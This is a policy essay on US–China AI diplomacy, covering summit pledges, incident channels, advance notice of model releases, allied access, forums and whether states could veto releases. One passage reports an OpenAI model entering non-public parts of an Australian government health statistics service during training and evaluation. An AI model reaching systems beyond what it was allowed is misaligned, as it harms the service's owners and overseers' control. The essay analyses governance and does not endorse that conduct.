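| Humans will take part in major military decisions that involve AI | Bessent, on CNBC | In no written statement |
| "Minimum guardrails" for AI | Trump, on NBC | The leaders did not discuss a definition |
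| Closer coordination on AI risks, with AI under human control | Xi, in the Chinese account | A proposal, with no mechanism |
| An action plan for relations between the two countries | The Chinese account | Agreed, but not specific to AI |
| Notice before a model's release | Nobody | Not reported |

The military understanding is the most specific of these. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* quotes Bessent's description of it, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that it appears in no written statement from the talks. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. By contrast, Xi and President Biden agreed in November 2024 that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, and the White House included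 that agreement in its written account of the meeting.

The guardrails are even vaguer. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) presents them as an agreement, but quotes Trump as saying only that both leaders thought it good to have some. Trump's own position is unclear. Mint cites a Fox News report that he said both leaders wanted regulations, but EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that at the summit he opposed global rules that could control or stifle AI.

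The official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), contains the action plan and Xi's appeal on AI but no new body, deadline or duty. The Taiwanese outlet udn reported in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* that another session of the dialogue would take place on 27 November. Neither government appears to have published results from that session.

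### Warning after an incident and notice before a release

The incident channel between China and the United States would carry a warning only after something had gone wrong. In *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (Caixin, 2026), Gilad Abiri calls it a good first step and therefore argues that the two countries should next discuss what developers must do before they release a powerful system.

The invented developer sends its reviewers the full notice on 8 February and may open paid access on 22 March. Suppose a customer uses the model to break into a foreign hospital on 5 April. The hospital's government might hear about the danger through the incident channel on 6 April. If it had received the notice when the reviewers did, it would have had 42 days to prepare before the first sale.

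Even for incidents, no threshold for reporting has been set. The Straits Times quotes an investor who asks whether the word "incident" covers a stolen model, a break-in by an AI system or a market crash. EconoTimes reports something close to a test case from June, when an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government health statistics service during internal training and evaluation. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had seen individual patients' records. If the service had been Chinese, American officials might have disagreed about whether to report the break-in within the hour or treat it as too minor to mention.

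That choice could be dangerous. In a *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* article that both outlets cite, Christopher LaRoche warns that either government could mistake such an accident for an attack. A prompt call would help only if the other side answered and believed the caller. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, the Pentagon asked for a call between the two defence chiefs, and China declined.

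No public statement specifies who would staff the AI channel or what the recipient should do after a warning. The Chinese and US armed forces have more practice communicating with each other. *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026), from the Chinese state-run outlet Global Times, reports that the two sides meet regularly to review their rules for encounters at sea and in the air. It also mentions a separate working group on crisis communication, which met in Washington in early November. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) calls for "a habit of talking" between the two capitals, and the maritime safety meetings are a fair model for that habit.

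Rival governments have also agreed to notify each other before acting. In 1988 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to give at least 24 hours' notice before launching a long-range ballistic missile, including the planned date, launch area and impact area. Neither could object to a launch. The notice worked because both knew which missiles were covered, whom to tell and what information to send, and because each could watch the launch with its own radar and satellites. The US–China arrangement on AI settles none of these points for a model release.

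A day's notice of a missile test is enough to prevent a false alarm, since the recipient only has to recognise the launch as a test. A hospital would need weeks to repair its network before a new model went on sale, but notice that early would also give a rival government's hackers and companies weeks to react.

### When allies want the same model

America's allies complained in 2026 about lacking access to an AI model. After Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April, European authorities asked for access, and the US government reportedly refused. Britain's AI Security Institute, however, had tested the model and published its results.

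The refusal mattered less for software made by the American partners. When a partner such as Apple uses the model to find and fix a flaw, its European customers get the same update. But none of the partners has much reason to examine the software that runs a Belgian hospital or a Polish water company. If another developer then releases an equally capable model without restrictions, attackers can search those systems for flaws before their owners have had the chance.

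The June directive that suspended foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 applied to allies and adversaries alike. Read literally, it cut off British government testers who had spent weeks looking for weaknesses in Fable 5's safeguards, unless an unpublished exemption covered them. Access to Mythos 5 later resumed only for approved American organisations.

Under existing agreements, the United States seems to have owed its allies very little. World Trade Organization rules on services mainly cover what a country lets in, and they make an exception for essential security interests. A 2007 agreement between the United States and the European Union sets out how each must protect the other's classified information, but it doesn't oblige either to share any. The memorandum Britain and the United States signed in 2024 on testing AI models together isn't a binding treaty. The Espoo Convention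 doesn't apply either, because its list of activities doesn't include software.

European law lets the Commission require companies to provide information about general-purpose models on the European market, and access to evaluate them. But American export restrictions can keep a model off that market, which leaves Europe with less power over it.

Allies have a better legal argument for a warning than for access. In 1949 the International Court of Justice held Albania responsible for the deaths of British sailors whose ships had struck mines in its waters, because Albania must have known about the mines and should have warned the ships. By analogy, if American officials learned from a test that a model could break into European water systems, they might have a duty to warn European governments. The analogy is contestable, because governments routinely find flaws in software and keep them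 secret for spying, and few other governments treat the silence itself as illegal.

The Europeans likewise had no obligation to the United States to protect the model from theft, limit who used it or tell Anthropic about the flaws they found. An American official could reasonably want all three promises before agreeing to share it. Under an agreement among allies, governments could make those promises in return for access for their named testers. The agreement could also require notice before a suspension, except in emergencies, and exempt the testers and any hospital in the middle of repairs from the suspension.

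### Which forum could handle it

The astronomers' 1995 draft would have used the UN Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space to consult states about messages to extraterrestrials. The table compares the committee with bodies that could be used to consult states about AI releases.

| Forum | Members | Speed | Power to decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN space committee, under the 1995 draft | More than 100 states today, plus any other interested state | Yearly sessions; works by consensus | Recommends; the General Assembly might then decide |
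| UN scientific panel on AI | 40 experts, who don't represent their governments | A yearly report | None |
| UN dialogue on AI governance | All UN members, with companies and other groups taking part | One meeting a year | None |
| Network of national AI institutes | Nine countries and the European Union at its founding in 2024; not China | Weeks, if members can already test the model | None, but members can agree on test methods |
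| A small group of states with leading developers | The United States, China and perhaps a few others | Days | Members could bind their own developers by law |

The UN General Assembly created the scientific panel and the dialogue in August 2025 and limited both to non-military matters. That limit is awkward to apply to a model that can attack networks, because a hospital's security team and a military hacking unit could use the same model. The United States voted against appointing the panel's members. Stan quotes a later remark by Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance".

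Neither UN body meets often enough to review individual releases. If the hypothetical developer's 60-day window for open weights fell at a random time of year, it would have about a 16 per cent chance of including a given annual meeting. The space committee would have been just as slow, but a delay hardly matters for a message that takes 12 years to arrive. The UN bodies are better suited to general questions, such as how much risk from open weights the world should accept, where broad membership matters more than a quick answer.

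The network of institutes has the technical staff that the UN bodies lack, and its members have run joint tests. But it does not include China, whose developers publish some of the most capable open-weight models. A notice sent only to the network would reach mostly allies of the United States.

A small group of the United States and China could act fastest and would include the governments with power over the developers. But the two countries have only a little over a fifth of the world's population and the most to gain from releasing models, so letting them decide would be like letting the five developers vote on their own products. Bessent's dialogue is the nearest thing to such a group. Although a finance minister and a trade negotiator lead it, it is the best place to start on a first agreement on notices, since no other forum includes both governments. They could copy each notice to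 the network, so that its members could test the model or warn their own hospitals.

### A notice from one rival to another

Suppose the hypothetical developer's government has promised to notify a rival government before paid access opens. It wants to share enough information for the rival to protect its hospitals without helping the rival's companies or hackers.

| Subject | What the notice discloses | What it leaves out | How the rival could check |
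|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | Paid access opens on 22 March | Plans for later products | It can see the launch |
| Ability | 3 complete attacks in 10 runs on an undefended network | The tools and instructions used in the test | It can repeat a similar test after the launch |
| Systems at risk | The kinds of software in which the model finds flaws | Working attack code | It can examine its own copies of the software |
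| Version | A digital fingerprint of the weights | The weights | If the developer later publishes the weights, it can compare them |
| Full test report | A digital fingerprint of the report | The report, until an agreed date | It can confirm that nobody has rewritten the report |

The last row uses the same kind of fingerprint as the developer's notice to its reviewers. The home government adds a long random number to the report, calculates the fingerprint of the whole file and sends only the fingerprint. The rival can't work out the report's contents from it. A year later the home government hands over the report and the random number, and the rival calculates the fingerprint again. If the two fingerprints match, the rival knows that the home government had this report on the day of the notice and can judge whether the notice was honest. The rival would discover a false notice too late to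 protect anyone from that model, but it would know how far to trust the next notice.

The fingerprint can't show whether the tests were adequate. A government that wanted to play down a model's abilities could run it with a small token budget and report the poor result accurately. To catch this before the launch, both governments could send test networks to a laboratory in a third country, perhaps Singapore. The laboratory would run the model on these networks through the developer's servers and give both governments the scores. The rival government would have to design its test network carefully, because a faithful copy of its power grid would reveal the grid's weaknesses to the home government.

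The rival also cannot be sure of receiving every notice it should. For public releases, it can compare the notices with the products that go on sale, so it would soon spot a missing one. It has no such check on models that a developer uses internally or supplies only to its own country's armed forces. An agreement covering those models would need inspectors, and neither government seems close to accepting them. According to EconoTimes, the Brookings researcher Kyle Chan has said cooperation might begin with non-sensitive technical information, which roughly describes the second column of the table.

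#### How a notice could start a race

Notifying a rival government before a release might make that country's companies hurry. Suppose one of them needs 60 more days to finish its safeguards, and will release early if it thinks a competitor is more likely than not to launch first. Without notice, it believes the foreign developer is equally likely to launch on any day in the next 180, so it puts the chance of a launch within 60 days at one in three and keeps working. If a notice then announces a launch in 42 days, that chance becomes a near certainty, and the company releases its model with unfinished safeguards.

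A notice can also make a company less likely to rush. If the notice gives a date 90 days away, the chance of a launch within 60 days falls from one in three to almost nothing. Early notices should therefore cause less rushing than late ones, though they also give hackers longer to prepare.

Governments could reduce the danger of giving a rival advance notice in two ways. First, the rival government could promise that its own developers won't bring forward a comparable release because of the notice. Each developer could deposit a cryptographic fingerprint of its planned launch date and reveal the date afterwards, so that others could check the promise, although plans also change for innocent reasons. Second, the government giving notice could send the details of a software flaw to the software's maker first and tell the rival once a repair is ready. The rival's hospitals would then receive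 the warning and the repair together, and its hackers would have less time to use the flaw.

Keeping release plans secret wouldn't prevent a race. Companies already guess at one another's launch dates from job advertisements, leaks and test results, and a company that fears a rival will launch first may rush its own release even without notice of the rival's plans.

### Should other countries be able to refuse?

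Governments could agree much more easily to notify one another than to give one another a veto over releases. Notification leaves each state in charge of its own companies, and the Lake Lanoux arbitrators resolved the dispute between France and Spain in the same way. A rival with a veto could block a useful model to help its own industry, and a repressive government could block one because dissidents might use it. In an AFP report carried by The Straits Times, Chan called an arms control treaty for AI very unlikely for the foreseeable future. A treaty giving foreign governments a veto over American products would be even harder to reach.

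Even well-meaning governments would block too much if each of them could refuse. Suppose each of the UN's 193 members wrongly refuses a useful release just 1 per cent of the time, independently of the others. The chance that at least one refuses is

1 − 0.99¹⁹³ ≈ 0.86,

so about six useful releases in seven would fail.

The case for consent begins with who bears the risk. If criminals used the invented developer's weights to shut down a hospital in Kenya, the patients would have no vote in the developer's country, no share in the developer's profits and probably no way to trace the attack to the model. Under what political philosophers call the all-affected principle, people affected by a decision should take part in making it. A warning may help the hospital prepare, but it doesn't satisfy the principle, because the patients are still exposed to a danger that somebody else chose for them.

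If people had to consent to every risk that others impose on them, most ordinary activities would be forbidden. Driving, for example, puts strangers at some risk without their agreement. Supporters of consent therefore usually require it only for risks that are serious and hard to reverse. Publishing the weights of a model that can break into hospital computer systems is irreversible, so the dispute is over how serious the risk is.

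Once a model's weights are published, they affect everyone, so no person or country can refuse them for itself alone. By contrast, a patient can refuse an operation without affecting anyone else, and under the Cartagena Protocol a country can refuse a modified seed while its neighbour plants it. Requiring individual consent to publish weights would give each person on Earth a veto. Some form of collective decision has to replace individual consent, though any outcome will overrule somebody.

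Governments also represent the people at risk imperfectly. Some were never elected, and those with leading developers have interests of their own. Still, a government would probably take more care if it had to answer foreign objections in writing. For paid access, notice with time for repairs seems enough, since the home government can order the developer to stop if the warnings prove right. If anyone plans to publish the weights of a model above the threshold, foreign governments should also be able to see the evidence and object, and the weights should not be released until those governments have received a reasoned reply.

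States could give real consent earlier, by agreeing to the rule itself. They would negotiate once over which models it covers, how long developers must wait and what counts as a good reason to go ahead. Each state could decline to join if the terms were too weak. A country that declined would still be exposed to every release, so it should also receive the notices.
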